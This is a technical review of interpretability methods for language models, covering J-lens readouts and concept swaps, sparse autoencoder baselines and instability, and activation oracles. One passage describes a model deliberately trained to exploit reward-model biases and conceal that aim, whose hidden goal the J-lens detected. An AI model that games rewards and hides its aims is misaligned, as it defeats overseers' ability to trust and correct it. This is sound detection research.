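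A single swap of France for China changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, or 101 at double strength. Swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none for number words. Failures were most common where the original concept aligned weakly with the stream.

Numbers can still be readable. As Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top J-lens token was first 21, then 42, then 49, and in patching experiments the same depths mattered for the calculation. The swaps may have failed because the model calculates with small numbers along directions other than the J-lens vectors for the words.

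These swaps show that J-lens vectors can change the answer, but other directions for the same concept might work just as well. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built concept vectors without the lens, split each into a J-space component and a remainder, and swapped the two parts separately. In one test, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. They computed each concept's vector from the prompt "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average over 100 other concepts. The J-space component accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance. The second test used two-step questions and a difference-of-means probe for each intermediate concept. About 10–15% of each probe's variance was in the J-space.

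| What they swapped | Naming an item: new item in the top five | Two-step question: matching answer first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space coordinates held at their normal values | 0% | 6% |

The naming test is weaker evidence than it seems. J-lens vectors are by definition the directions that tend to make the model output a word, so a remainder without them should be bad at making the model output it. Gurnee and colleagues also scaled every change to the same length. The J-space component is normally about a quarter as long as the whole vector (√0.065 ≈ 0.25), so the scaling made it about four times stronger than usual relative to the remainder. The 6–7% share isn't evidence by itself either, because in 4,096 dimensions the best 16 of 100,000 random directions would explain more than 5%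 of any vector, though less in a wider stream.

The two-step questions are better evidence, because the concept that changes is not the word the model outputs. The remainder had some effect on these questions, but most of that effect disappeared when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers. The model's reasoning on these questions therefore seems to depend on a small, readable part of the stream.

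### What the model can do without these words

A word that appears in a J-lens readout may not matter for the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages and replaced the J-lens vector for each passage's language with the vector for another language. When they replaced Spanish with French for a Spanish passage, the model said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked, and it still noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often in all these tasks.

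The model can use information that the J-lens does not show. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the readouts. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same swap did not change the line breaks.

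The J-lens and probes can also disagree. Past-tense sentences raised a tense probe's score by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. An instruction to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python raised "python" in the ranking but barely changed the score of a probe for real Python code. The J-lens seems to track what the model is ready to write about, which may differ from what it has detected in the text. A word's absence from the top of the ranking is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

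Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position over a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Sonnet 4.5 kept nearly its full score on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment, judging whether sentences are grammatical, picking the odd one out and finding answers in a given text. The heaviest ablation reduced its accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero. Its performance on translation, summarising, analogies, trivia questions, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5.

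The tasks the model still did well on mostly let it choose or copy an answer, while the tasks it did worse on required it to produce one, so the form of the answer may explain part of the difference. But it can't explain why performance on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. That result fits the idea that written steps do what the J-space otherwise does. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space.

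### Why noise also produces a word list

A lens returns a ranked list of words for every vector, including random vectors and those of an untrained network, because any set of scores can be ranked. With random scores for 100,000 tokens, the best token typically lies more than four standard deviations above the average, which looks decisive. The list may even look coherent, because related words tend to have similar rows in the unembedding. Noise that happens to give "ocean" a high score will often give "sea" one as well.

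This gets worse when researchers can choose which layers and tokens to look at. Reading ten words per token at each of 25 layers gives 250,000 words for a 1,000-token text, and some of them will seem relevant to almost any theory about what the model is doing.

One remedy is to choose the word and the position beforehand, as Gurnee and colleagues did when they compared the lenses. If all 100,000 tokens were equally likely to appear, a given word would reach the top ten at one or more of 25 layers by chance at most 0.25% of the time. But some tokens are more likely than others, so researchers also need to check how often the same word appears when it shouldn't. In one experiment, the prompt told the model to keep a concept in mind, such as citrus fruits, while copying an unrelated sentence. The concept often became the top token, which almost never happened without the instruction. But for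 two of three types of task, merely mentioning the concept in the prompt had nearly the same effect, so comparing against a prompt without the word is too weak a test.

A second model can also serve as the baseline. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that others had trained to exploit the biases of reward models (which score answers during training) and to hide this aim. At the start of its answers, "reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 J-lens tokens, even for questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared there in a comparison model without the hidden aim. The logit lens showed neither word at the same positions in the model with the hidden aim.

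Claims about J-lens vectors as a group need to be tested against random directions, preferably ones with a similar arrangement. To test whether some attention heads specialise in passing these vectors between positions, Gurnee and colleagues compared the vectors with a randomly rotated copy of the whole set, which preserves all the angles between them. The heads that best transmitted the real vectors stood out clearly from those that best transmitted the copy. None of these baselines can rule out coincidence when someone picks a single striking readout from a long transcript. Checking for that requires looking up how often the same words appear in unrelated texts.

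### Limits, criticism and replications

The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they averaged the stream vectors at the end of passages that the word would naturally continue, subtracted the average over all other words, and multiplied by the inverse covariance matrix. The same calculation gives the best direction for separating two classes. The template lens reads "blackmail" as one word. Swapping the Tchaikovsky template for the Beethoven one changed the answer to a question about the composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German". Like the tuned lens, though, the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer.

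A list of words also doesn't show which concepts go together. A text about a red car and a blue house could give the same four words as one about a blue car and a red house. The model may well keep track of the difference, but the J-lens treats its contents as an unordered collection. At some positions, the top words make no sense to a reader. Gurnee and colleagues have not measured how often this happens, so users can't infer from their examples what proportion of readouts they should expect to understand.

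Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and worked on the Othello probes, wrote another part of the invited commentary. He reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He is convinced that models keep intermediate results in some kind of working memory, and that the J-lens is better than the logit lens at finding it. He expects a concept to have a consistent direction if many parts of the model write and read it, but not necessarily if only one circuit uses it. He also thinks it highly unlikely that such concepts match the vocabulary one to one. He expects the J-lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but also to produce many false positives and miss important things.

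Nanda is less convinced by the finer claims about the structure of the J-space, some of which may not hold in other models. One is that the next MLP amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. J-lens vectors are defined as the directions along which a small change has the largest average effect on a token's score, and that effect passes through the next MLP, so part of the amplification follows from the definition. The swaps are less affected by this problem because they test whether the model gives a particular answer.

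Anthropic has released code for the J-lens, and the website Neuronpedia hosts readouts for open models, so others can check the results without access to Claude.

### How little the output exposes

The final readout reveals only a narrow part of the stream at a time. If 20 tokens are plausible continuations, their relative probabilities depend only on the stream's components along 19 differences between their unembedding rows, even though the stream has thousands of dimensions. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, measured this part in 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The paper splits each stream vector into its projection on the predicted token's unembedding row, its components along two groups of axes on which the rest varied most between prompts, and everything else.

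He counted dimensions with the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the axes. Two axes with equal variances count as 2, but variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2. The predicted token's direction and the two groups of axes had fewer than 20 effective dimensions in total on prompts that call for a one-token answer, regardless of the stream's width. The predicted token's direction was nearly perpendicular to the axes of greatest variance, so searching for large variance would mostly miss it.

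Interventions showed that the models also use the rest of the stream. Disturbing the first group of axes changed the output immediately, and disturbing the second changed it several tokens later. The large remainder aligned only weakly with the readout, yet the models depended on it at every step. The figure of fewer than 20 dimensions is harder to interpret because only the first component comes from the unembedding, while the two groups of axes depend on how the chosen prompts differ from one another. As Guda acknowledges, more varied prompts can require more dimensions. His results show that a model computes with much more than it exposes in one prediction, but they do not set a fixed limit on how much can be read through the vocabulary.

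Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise a more direct problem for lenses in *Lexical Reference Frames*. A lens uses the same direction for a token in every text. But the direction that changes the token's score fastest, which is the gradient of the score with respect to the stream vector, depends on the preceding text because the remaining layers attend to that text. Suppose the gradient direction is (1, 0) in one text and (0, 1) in another. The best single direction for both is (1, 1)/√2, which has a cosine of only 0.71 with each.

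If κ is the average cosine between a token's directions in different texts, no fixed direction can have an average cosine above √κ with those directions. Halfway through the layers of SmolLM3-3B and OLMo3-7B, two open models, this limit is 0.30 and 0.35 respectively. At that depth in OLMo3-7B, the logit lens was on average 75 degrees away from the right direction, and the J-lens was 77 degrees away, a cosine of about 0.22. Gu and colleagues also found that the right directions lie almost entirely outside the directions in which the stream varies, much as Guda found for the predicted token.

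Their alternative, LexFrame, runs the stream vector through the model's own remaining layers but limits how many times information can pass between positions. With zero rounds, it replaces each attention layer's output with a typical value. With one round, the current position can attend to the earlier ones, which do not attend to each other. With unlimited rounds, it is the same as the model, so every layer's readout equals the final output. One round was enough to reach an average cosine of 0.97 with the right directions from the middle of both models, and to predict the output to within about 0.16 nats on average.

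Matching the model's output is a questionable goal for a method meant to show intermediate steps. With one round of attention, LexFrame's readouts settled on the model's final top token for the last four fifths of the layers on average. On the question about Mars, a method like this might show "red" for most of the network, as the tuned lens did. The J-lens scored low on this measure, as Gurnee and colleagues would expect.

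Gu and colleagues' result about directions doesn't depend on that choice of goal, but it covers only the prediction at the current position. The J-lens also averages over effects on later positions, so a vector for "Mars" could be a poor guide to the next word and still describe what the model might say a sentence later. Their limit also applies to an average over texts and tokens, so it is compatible with swaps that work well for countries and fail for number words. It does mean that the J-lens vector for a word is usually a rough approximation to the direction that matters in a given text, so someone who wants to change one particular prediction should compute the direction for that text.

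## Decomposing the stream into a learned dictionary of directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a long list of directions from the stream vectors themselves. Its training objective favours rebuilding each vector as a sum of only a few of those directions. It doesn't need the model's vocabulary, which gives a lens its directions, or the labelled examples that give a probe its direction. If the third claim is right and most features are single directions that combine in sparse sums, an SAE is the obvious tool for finding them.

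### How a sparse autoencoder works

For a stream vector h, an SAE computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The encoder produces one number for each dictionary entry, and the function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder then multiplies each remaining number by its entry's direction, a column of W_dec with length 1, and adds up the results. Researchers usually call the entries "features" too, but "entry" is the safer word because tests have to establish whether an entry matches a feature of the model.

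Training adjusts both matrices to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ,

where λ sets the price of using entries. Take the earlier example of three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, and suppose that the encoder reads along the same directions the decoder writes. If h is twice the first direction, the encoder gets 2, −1 and −1. Setting the negative numbers to zero leaves 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder rebuilds h exactly.

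The penalty also makes the strengths too small. If an entry's correct strength is 2 and λ = 0.4, minimising (2 − z)² + 0.4z gives z = 1.8. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each vector, BatchTopK keeps the largest across a whole batch of vectors, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry.

This training doesn't label the dictionary's entries. To label an entry, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active and have a language model describe what they share. A second model then uses the description to predict where the entry will be active. For example, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages per entry and tested each description on 50 passages that activated the entry and 50 that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The score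 depends only on when an entry is active, which the encoder determines, and not on the direction the decoder writes.

### What the first dictionaries found

Barez and colleagues trace the method to decades of work on sparse coding, which neuroscientists had used to model vision. In 2023, Cunningham and others applied it to the streams of small language models. The same year, Bricken and others at Anthropic applied it to the neurons of a one-layer transformer and found entries that were active on DNA sequences, legal language and other recognisable kinds of text. Templeton and others, also at Anthropic, scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. One entry responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they forced it to a very high value, the model produced replies identifying itself as the bridge.

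Many people took these results as support for the third claim. A few dictionary entries at a time could reconstruct much of each vector, people could name a large share of the entries, and changing some of them changed the output in the expected way. But finding a sparse sum is not evidence for the claim, because the training objective imposes one on any data. The evidence depends on how well the sum matches the vector and what its terms mean, and both need to be compared with a baseline.

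### Freezing part of the dictionary at random

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, at layer 12 of 26. The stream has 2,304 dimensions, and each dictionary had 73,728 entries. They also trained three constrained versions. The first froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values. The second froze the encoder's weights at their random starting values, so training could change only the thresholds and the decoder. The third, called "soft-frozen", let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

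If the usual scores measure how well an SAE finds the model's features, these versions should do much worse. The paper reports that they nearly matched the normal SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for the labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Sparse probing picks the entry that best separates texts with a concept from texts without it, and measures how well that entry alone classifies new texts. Causal editing tries to change one fact while leaving others alone. For instance, it replaces some of the strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

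These figures come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the normal SAE on everything. The averages over three training runs, for BatchTopK with 160 active entries, were:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one entry | Probing, five entries | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
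| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Much of what a random decoder can reconstruct is due to the large number of directions it has. Given 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the 160 best aligned with any vector account for about 43% of its squared length when weighted optimally. A frozen decoder with uniformly random directions also explained 43% of the variance. The exact match is partly luck, since a trained encoder doesn't have to pick the best-aligned directions. The 57% in the table comes from random directions that Korznikov and colleagues drew to match the stream's covariance, so that decoder already contains some information about the data.

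The frozen decoder's good probing score is also expected, because probing depends on when an entry is active and this version has a fully trained encoder. The frozen encoder is the better control for both probing and labels. Only about 30% of its entries had labels that scored above 0.7, whereas the average label score for a normal SAE was 0.90. It still scored 0.64 in probing, because some of its 73,728 random readouts will correlate with almost any concept, and the test picks the best one.

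The soft-frozen version performs best overall, but its directions are far from random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can be written as 0.8r + 0.6v, where r is the random start and v is set by training. If v lies along one of the model's features, the entry has a cosine of 0.6 with that feature, whereas the best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the chance that any entry could reach a given feature exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵, but this doesn't rule out a partial match, which may be enough for these tests. The result therefore shows that the scores hardly drop when 64% of each direction's squared length is noise, but not that they would be just as high without learning.

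The versions differ more in causal editing than the headline scores suggest. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. One failed SAE in the paper, which explained none of the variance, scored 0.485. The normal SAE scored 0.22 above 0.5, while the frozen decoder scored only 0.05 above it. But at layer 19, all versions scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the comparison there is uninformative because neither trained nor random entries had much effect.

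Across all layers, models and designs, normal SAEs significantly beat the frozen versions in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Each version had three runs, so the comparisons that missed significance are weak evidence that the two perform equally well.

Other experiments also found that training helps, by an amount that depends on the baseline. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) ablated dictionary entries and measured the effect. On this test, a trained dictionary beat an untrained one by a factor of 2.1 but a soft-frozen one by a factor of only 1.19. The paper attributes most of the advantage to the encoder. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compared trained SAEs with random-decoder SAEs in vision models. In one setting, the trained SAEs left 10.5% of the variance unexplained with 552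 active entries, compared with 18.5% and 1,177 entries for the random-decoder SAEs.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". That seems right, and the findings provide even less evidence against the hypothesis, because a score that random directions can match doesn't show whether better directions exist. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and comparing them with it on every metric used to support it. Nobody appears to have published a design yet that clearly beats all three on all of these metrics.

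### Data for which the answer is known

Nobody can check a dictionary against the true features of a real model. Korznikov and colleagues therefore also generated artificial vectors from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active entries. The third claim is true of these data by construction, so any failure is due to the SAE.

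When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones), recovered almost none. BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any dictionary entry. In a more realistic version, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%.

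An SAE can have high explained variance and still recover features this poorly because common features dominate the average. With the frequencies used here, the most common 8% of features account for 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. Missing the other 57% barely lowers explained variance, even though they may include the features a safety researcher is looking for. The rarest appears about once in 300,000 vectors.

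The data are probably more crowded than a real stream. By the earlier estimate for superposition, 20 active features in 100 dimensions shift the projection on an unrelated direction by about 0.45, compared with 0.26 for 160 active features in 2,304 dimensions. Crowding can't be the whole explanation, because TopK still worked on crowded data when all features were equally common. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions.

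Frozen versions of TopK also did well on Gemma, and Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that TopK's advantage on artificial data doesn't carry over to real models. This doesn't follow, because if the standard scores don't indicate whether an SAE has found the true features, as the paper argues, then similar scores aren't evidence that TopK failed to find them.

### Dictionaries for an untrained model

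An untrained transformer is a useful baseline for SAEs too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used the normal trained models, the same models before training, and copies in which they had replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. A language model then scored the labels by judging whether a passage had the right words marked.

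In many cases the scores for trained and random models were similar, especially for the largest model. But giving a token a new random embedding every time it occurred brought the scores down to about the level of guessing.

That control suggests that enough of a token's embedding survives the random layers for an SAE to detect it, since a random network still maps every "span" to the same embedding. In Pythia-6.9B, each dictionary had 262,144 entries for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, more than enough for one per token. "Active on the word 'span'" is an accurate label for such an entry, and another model can easily use it to predict where the entry is active.

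Heap and colleagues found evidence for this by measuring how many different tokens activated each entry. In the trained models, the range of tokens widened with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, each entry was activated by only one or a few tokens at every layer. The two kinds of dictionary therefore differ in a way that the usual score doesn't capture.

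Defenders made much the same point in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One commenter said that single-token entries are the easiest to label, and that all three sampled entries they had looked at for the random model were of this kind. Others recalled that Bricken and colleagues had trained a dictionary on a random one-layer model in 2023. That dictionary also had many single-token entries, along with others that were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of code or LaTeX and that the researchers couldn't sensibly describe. Bricken and colleagues' label scores did separate the trained model from the random one. Heap and colleagues confirm that this gap is larger in small models than in large ones.

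So a high average label score is not evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned, but the study has no bearing on the third claim about trained models. A commenter suggested a more worrying possibility, that SAEs learn the features of the data rather than those of the model. Text is full of sparse patterns, and even a random network passes some of them on. A dictionary for a trained model could contain many accurate descriptions of such patterns even if the model used none of them.

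### Training twice on the same data

If a stream vector has one true decomposition and SAEs find it, two SAEs trained on the same vectors from different random starting points should agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the entries of two such SAEs to match as closely as possible. They counted a pair as shared if its encoder vectors and its decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of entries were shared between SAEs with 131,000 entries trained on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, and 42% were shared for a block of the much smaller Pythia-160M. Even when they compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the entries in one had no match in any of the others.

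Many of the unmatched entries had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. Any single dictionary therefore leaves out some directions that another would include.

How many entries two SAEs share depends on their design and training. Older SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty λ shared more entries than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of small dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of entries were shared. SAEs shared fewer entries when their dictionaries were larger and more when they were trained for longer. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's dictionary is a useful way to divide up the space, not a list of the features the model actually uses.

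These percentages count every entry equally, however rarely it is active. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at what the unstable entries contribute. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7, each with 16,384 entries. An entry reappeared in another SAE about 75% of the time on average, and most entries reappeared either nearly always or almost never. (They compared only decoder directions, which is a looser test than Paulo and Belrose's.)

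The unstable entries were active on 0.18% of tokens, and the stable ones on 0.44%. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four unstable entries for every stable one, but deleting the stable ones still did far more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Substrings were mentioned in 39% of the labels for unstable entries, compared with 11% for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the most stable entries from many runs into new dictionaries, which after brief further training explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones.

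The reply to the instability result is that the most important features are consistent across SAEs. This is a good reply for common features, but it doesn't help anyone who needs a complete list.

The unstable entries may also reflect something real. Suppose the model represents a property as a point in a plane, such as a position on a circle. One SAE might cover the plane with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300. No direction in the first has a cosine above 0.5 with any in the second, so the two share no entries, yet they describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues report that unstable entries from different runs span similar subspaces. But these subspaces are large, with an effective dimension around 60% of the stream's, and a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of any vector.

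Instability counts against the hypothesis only if this second explanation is right, because the third claim fails for a property whose real unit is a plane. If training runs merely got stuck at different solutions, the instability is a limitation of the dictionary-learning method. The seed experiments alone don't show which explanation covers most of the unstable entries.

### Splitting and absorption

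A dictionary's size can also affect which entries it contains. Several specific entries in a larger dictionary may replace one general entry in a smaller one, which researchers call feature splitting. Chanin and others described a related problem, absorption, in which a general entry remains but is inactive on some inputs where it should be active. For example, an entry for words beginning with L may be inactive on "lion" because a specific entry for "lion" is active.

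The training objective encourages this. Suppose the model writes a vector a for words starting with L and a perpendicular vector b for lions, each of length 1, so that "lion" gives a + b. A faithful dictionary uses two entries of strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with an entry along (a + b)/√2 needs only that entry, at strength √2, and gets the same reconstruction with a penalty of about 1.41λ. The L entry is then inactive on "lion", although the model wrote a to the stream. Using that entry to find words starting with L would therefore miss some, even in a model that satisfies the third claim perfectly.

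Leask and others questioned whether entries are basic units. They trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first and found that many entries broke down into others. An entry for Einstein, for instance, was partly made up of entries for scientists, Germany and famous people. They also found that entries change with dictionary size, and concluded that SAEs don't find "canonical" units. A defender can answer that the true units are whatever remains once nothing breaks down any further, but this answer is useful only if experiments find such units.

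*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) is the most developed attempt to show that they do. The paper assumes that vectors are exact sums of at most K "atomic" directions, drawn from a fixed list and combined in every possible way. It proves that any other dictionary that describes the same vectors exactly with fewer entries must sometimes use at least twice as many at once. It gives the example of someone who often sees a tree next to a pavement. A single word for the pair saves space, but describing a tree on its own then also requires a word for "without a pavement", which cancels the saving.

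They also prove, under further conditions, that a dictionary that is too small still recovers the most common atoms. If this holds for SAEs, many directions in a small one should recur in every larger one. They tested this on two models that turn a whole text into one vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-entry SAEs had a match in all five larger sizes. When they trained SAEs on different collections of text, 26–59% of directions matched. Principal components, the axes along which vectors vary most, matched in at most 15% of cases and typically in 1%.

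The theory also predicts that general entries lost to splitting should reappear in still larger dictionaries. For words starting with "a", recovery did fall and then rise as the dictionaries grew. But the dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active entries as the largest, which suggests that splitting happens mainly because too few entries can be active. A 4,096-entry SAE had one entry for mathematical transformations, the Transformers films and electrical transformers, while the largest SAE had a separate entry for each.

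Peng and colleagues' results are the best evidence that splitting does not refute the third claim. They also fit with the seed experiments, if large dictionaries keep the common directions and add rare ones that vary from run to run. But the two models produce one vector per text, and nobody knows yet whether a language model's stream behaves the same way at each token. The persistence of these directions also doesn't show that later layers read them.

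### The remainder

All of this concerns only the part of the vector that SAEs reproduce. The normal SAE on Gemma left 15% of the variance unexplained at layer 12, and by the earlier calculation even 1% can contain dozens of features.

One can test whether the remainder matters by replacing the original vector in the stream with the reconstruction. Heap and colleagues divide the resulting increase in the model's loss by the increase from replacing the vector with zeros. This ratio can make an SAE look better than it is, because using zeros raises the loss so much. Suppose the loss is 3 nats normally, 12 with zeros and 3.3 with the reconstruction. The ratio is then only about 3%, although an extra 0.3 nats per token would make the model distinctly worse at predicting text.

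In 2024, Engels and others studied the remainder, which they called the dark matter of SAEs. They found that a linear function of the stream vector could predict about half of it. Some of this predictable half could be features that the dictionary hasn't learned yet. Some may be a side effect of the method, like the shrinkage in the first example, where a strength of 2 came back as 1.8. The missing 0.2 lies along a direction the dictionary already has, so no feature is missing.

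The other half seemed to contain fewer unlearned features, and SAEs trained on it did worse, but it still accounted for a proportionate share of the rise in the model's loss. Engels and others also found that larger SAEs did poorly on mostly the same passages as smaller ones. This weakens the argument that a bigger dictionary will eventually account for everything, but doesn't refute it, because rare features might be concentrated in those passages.

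The remainder is the most direct evidence on the fourth claim, that the vector holds nothing besides the sparse sum. That claim is false for every existing SAE, since removing the remainder changes what later layers do. It is an open question whether a better dictionary would capture everything important. Part of the remainder could be features that aren't single directions, and part could be errors the encoder makes even with a perfect dictionary, so its size can't count fully against the third claim either.

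### Whether the dictionary is useful

A decomposition that captured the model's own units should make practical tasks easier, even if nobody could check the units directly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on such tasks and announced that it would give SAE research lower priority. In one task, ordinary linear probes on the stream detected harmful requests almost perfectly, even on new kinds of prompts, where probes restricted to a handful of SAE entries did noticeably worse. In AxBench, simple baselines also beat SAEs at steering.

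*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reached a similar conclusion across many classification datasets. SAE-based probes beat ordinary methods on some datasets, but having them as an additional option to choose from didn't consistently improve results.

These are failures of the tool, and in one respect they support the hypothesis. The probe that did better is itself a single direction in the stream, so the concept was linearly readable but the dictionary lacked a good entry for it. Absorption would produce this result, because a general entry that doesn't activate on some of its cases makes a poor detector. The same result would occur if a labelled concept such as "harmful request" were a mixture of several features, since one shouldn't then expect a single entry for it.

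Defenders reply that SAEs are meant for finding concepts nobody has labelled. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested them on some tasks of that kind, such as spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality data. SAEs looked promising at first, but simple methods without an SAE achieved similar results. The paper doesn't rule out that SAEs help with other tasks. Finding an unknown concept inside a model is harder to score than any of the tasks it tried, because a fair test requires someone to hide a concept in the model without telling the searchers what it is.

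## Having a language model put a direction into words

A lens translates a stream vector into single tokens, and the label of a dictionary entry describes the passages that activate it. Several newer methods instead feed the vector itself to a language model, which writes sentences about it. The model writes fluent sentences whatever vector it receives, so these methods are only as good as the standard they use to decide whether a description is correct.

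### From patching to trained describers

*Patchscopes* (2024) needs no training. It takes a stream vector from one run and substitutes it for the vector of a placeholder token at the end of a second prompt, such as a request to describe something. The model's continuation is the description. With other choices of prompt, model and layer, the same method reproduces older ones, including the logit lens.

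This procedure doesn't define a right answer, so researchers test it on texts that imply a known fact, such as a country's currency, and check whether the output contains that fact. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) describes the usual test, which patches the vector into each layer in turn and counts a success if any of the outputs contains the answer. This test is lenient, because a method that picked one of 100 possible answers at random in each of 32 layers would succeed more than a quarter of the time.

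Activation oracles, which Karvonen and others introduced in 2025, add training. An oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study that answers questions about its stream vectors. It receives a vector v at a placeholder token, after the second layer, where the method changes the placeholder's own stream vector r to

r′ = r + ‖r‖ · v/‖v‖.

The scaling makes the added part exactly as long as r. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists three kinds of training material: questions with written answers, yes-or-no classification tasks, and web text in which the oracle predicts the tokens before or after the given vectors. In training, the oracle's answer is right if it matches the written answer or the actual text. But a written answer is only a guess at what a vector contains. Bauer and colleagues think many answers in the original question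 set are hard to retrieve from the vectors, and training on them may teach the oracle to guess.

For the paper's own question set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two. It then wrote a question about the second part that was hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from that part's vectors. This question set, together with three smaller changes, raised the average score on the paper's benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where chance is 0.

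The improved oracles still often make things up. Sampling several answers helps to spot this. In one test, the oracle had to name a secret word that a model was avoiding, and single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. An oracle can still repeat the same wrong guess ten times, so agreement isn't proof. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that a vector can contain a concept that the oracle fails to put into words, so a concept's absence from the answers is weak evidence that the vector lacks it.

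Natural-language autoencoders (NLAs), introduced by Fraser-Taliente and others in 2026, are trained without written answers. One model, the describer, describes a stream vector, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the describer when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) includes, for comparison, an NLA whose rebuilt vectors explained about 75% of the variance. A false description can still earn a high reward. If the describer wrote "Australia" whenever a vector contained Indonesia, the reconstructor could learn to turn "Australia" back into Indonesia.

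### Answers from the describer's own knowledge

The main objection to all these methods is that the describer can answer from facts it learned in training instead of from the vector. Suppose a vector shows only that a text mentions the United States. If asked about the currency, the describer can answer "dollar" whether or not the model under study has computed it, so the correct answer isn't evidence that the vector contains it.

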